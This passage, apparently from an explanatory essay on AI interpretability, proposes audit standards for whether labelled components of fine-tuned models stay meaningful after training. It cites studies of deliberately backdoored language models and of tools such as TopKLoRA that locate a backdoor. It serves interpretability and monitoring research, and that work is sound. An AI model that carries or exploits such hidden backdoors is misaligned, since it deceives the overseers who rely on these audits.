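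The verdict is **partly retained** if some of the old labels survive blind relabelling, the corresponding components have the expected effects in the final model, and both results are better than the twin's. The auditor would report the coverage with the verdict. The engineer's adapter could receive this verdict, with 33% coverage, if its labels passed the other tests. The soft CBM might also receive it, because its concept loss ties each score to a name throughout training, but the missing tests would have to be run first. Even then, the auditor would have to note that the scores also carry other information.

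A **readable final model** has current labels that pass the tests and cover enough of the behaviours the auditor lists. The auditor should decide how much coverage is enough before seeing the results, and a medical system may need more than a tool for sorting holiday photographs. The standard doesn't depend on how the model started or how far it moved during training, so a model trained the same way from an ordinary initialization could meet it even if the specially initialized model did not.

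TopKLoRA has the best causal evidence of the three systems, but it doesn't fit any of these verdicts yet because its components have no names. If someone named the components and tested the names, the result could be a readable final model for that one backdoor.

### Whether the standard is too strict

A developer could object that hardly anyone will run all these tests. Twins multiply the cost of training, blind readers would have thousands of components to describe, and none of the three systems in the table passes every test. If the standard is that strict, developers may stop trying to make their models readable, and auditors could lose partial tools that are better than nothing.

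The work required is manageable for adapters. Masiak and colleagues trained 75 backdoored models, some with seven billion parameters, and added matching models without backdoors. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU for each SAE, including those with random directions. The readers can describe a random sample of components instead of all of them. If 80 of 100 sampled labels are accurate, the share of accurate labels in the whole adapter is probably within about 8 percentage points of 80%.

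The objection is stronger for models that learn named concepts from the beginning, such as Steerling-8B, because training a full twin would mean repeating all of pretraining. Developers of such models could train smaller twins, as Guide Labs did for some of its comparisons. They would then have to say that the evidence comes from smaller models, which would make it weaker.

A narrow claim also needs fewer tests. Someone who claims only that an adapter started from labelled directions has to show that the starting labels were accurate, and doesn't need a twin. Someone who wants others to rely on the labels when they approve, repair or monitor a trained model needs the full set of tests. A system that falls short can still be worth using. Models trained with SAILS refuse more harmful requests than models trained with ordinary LoRA, whether or not anyone can read the final directions. Wang and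 colleagues list the movement of the SAILS span as a limit on how strictly those directions can be interpreted.
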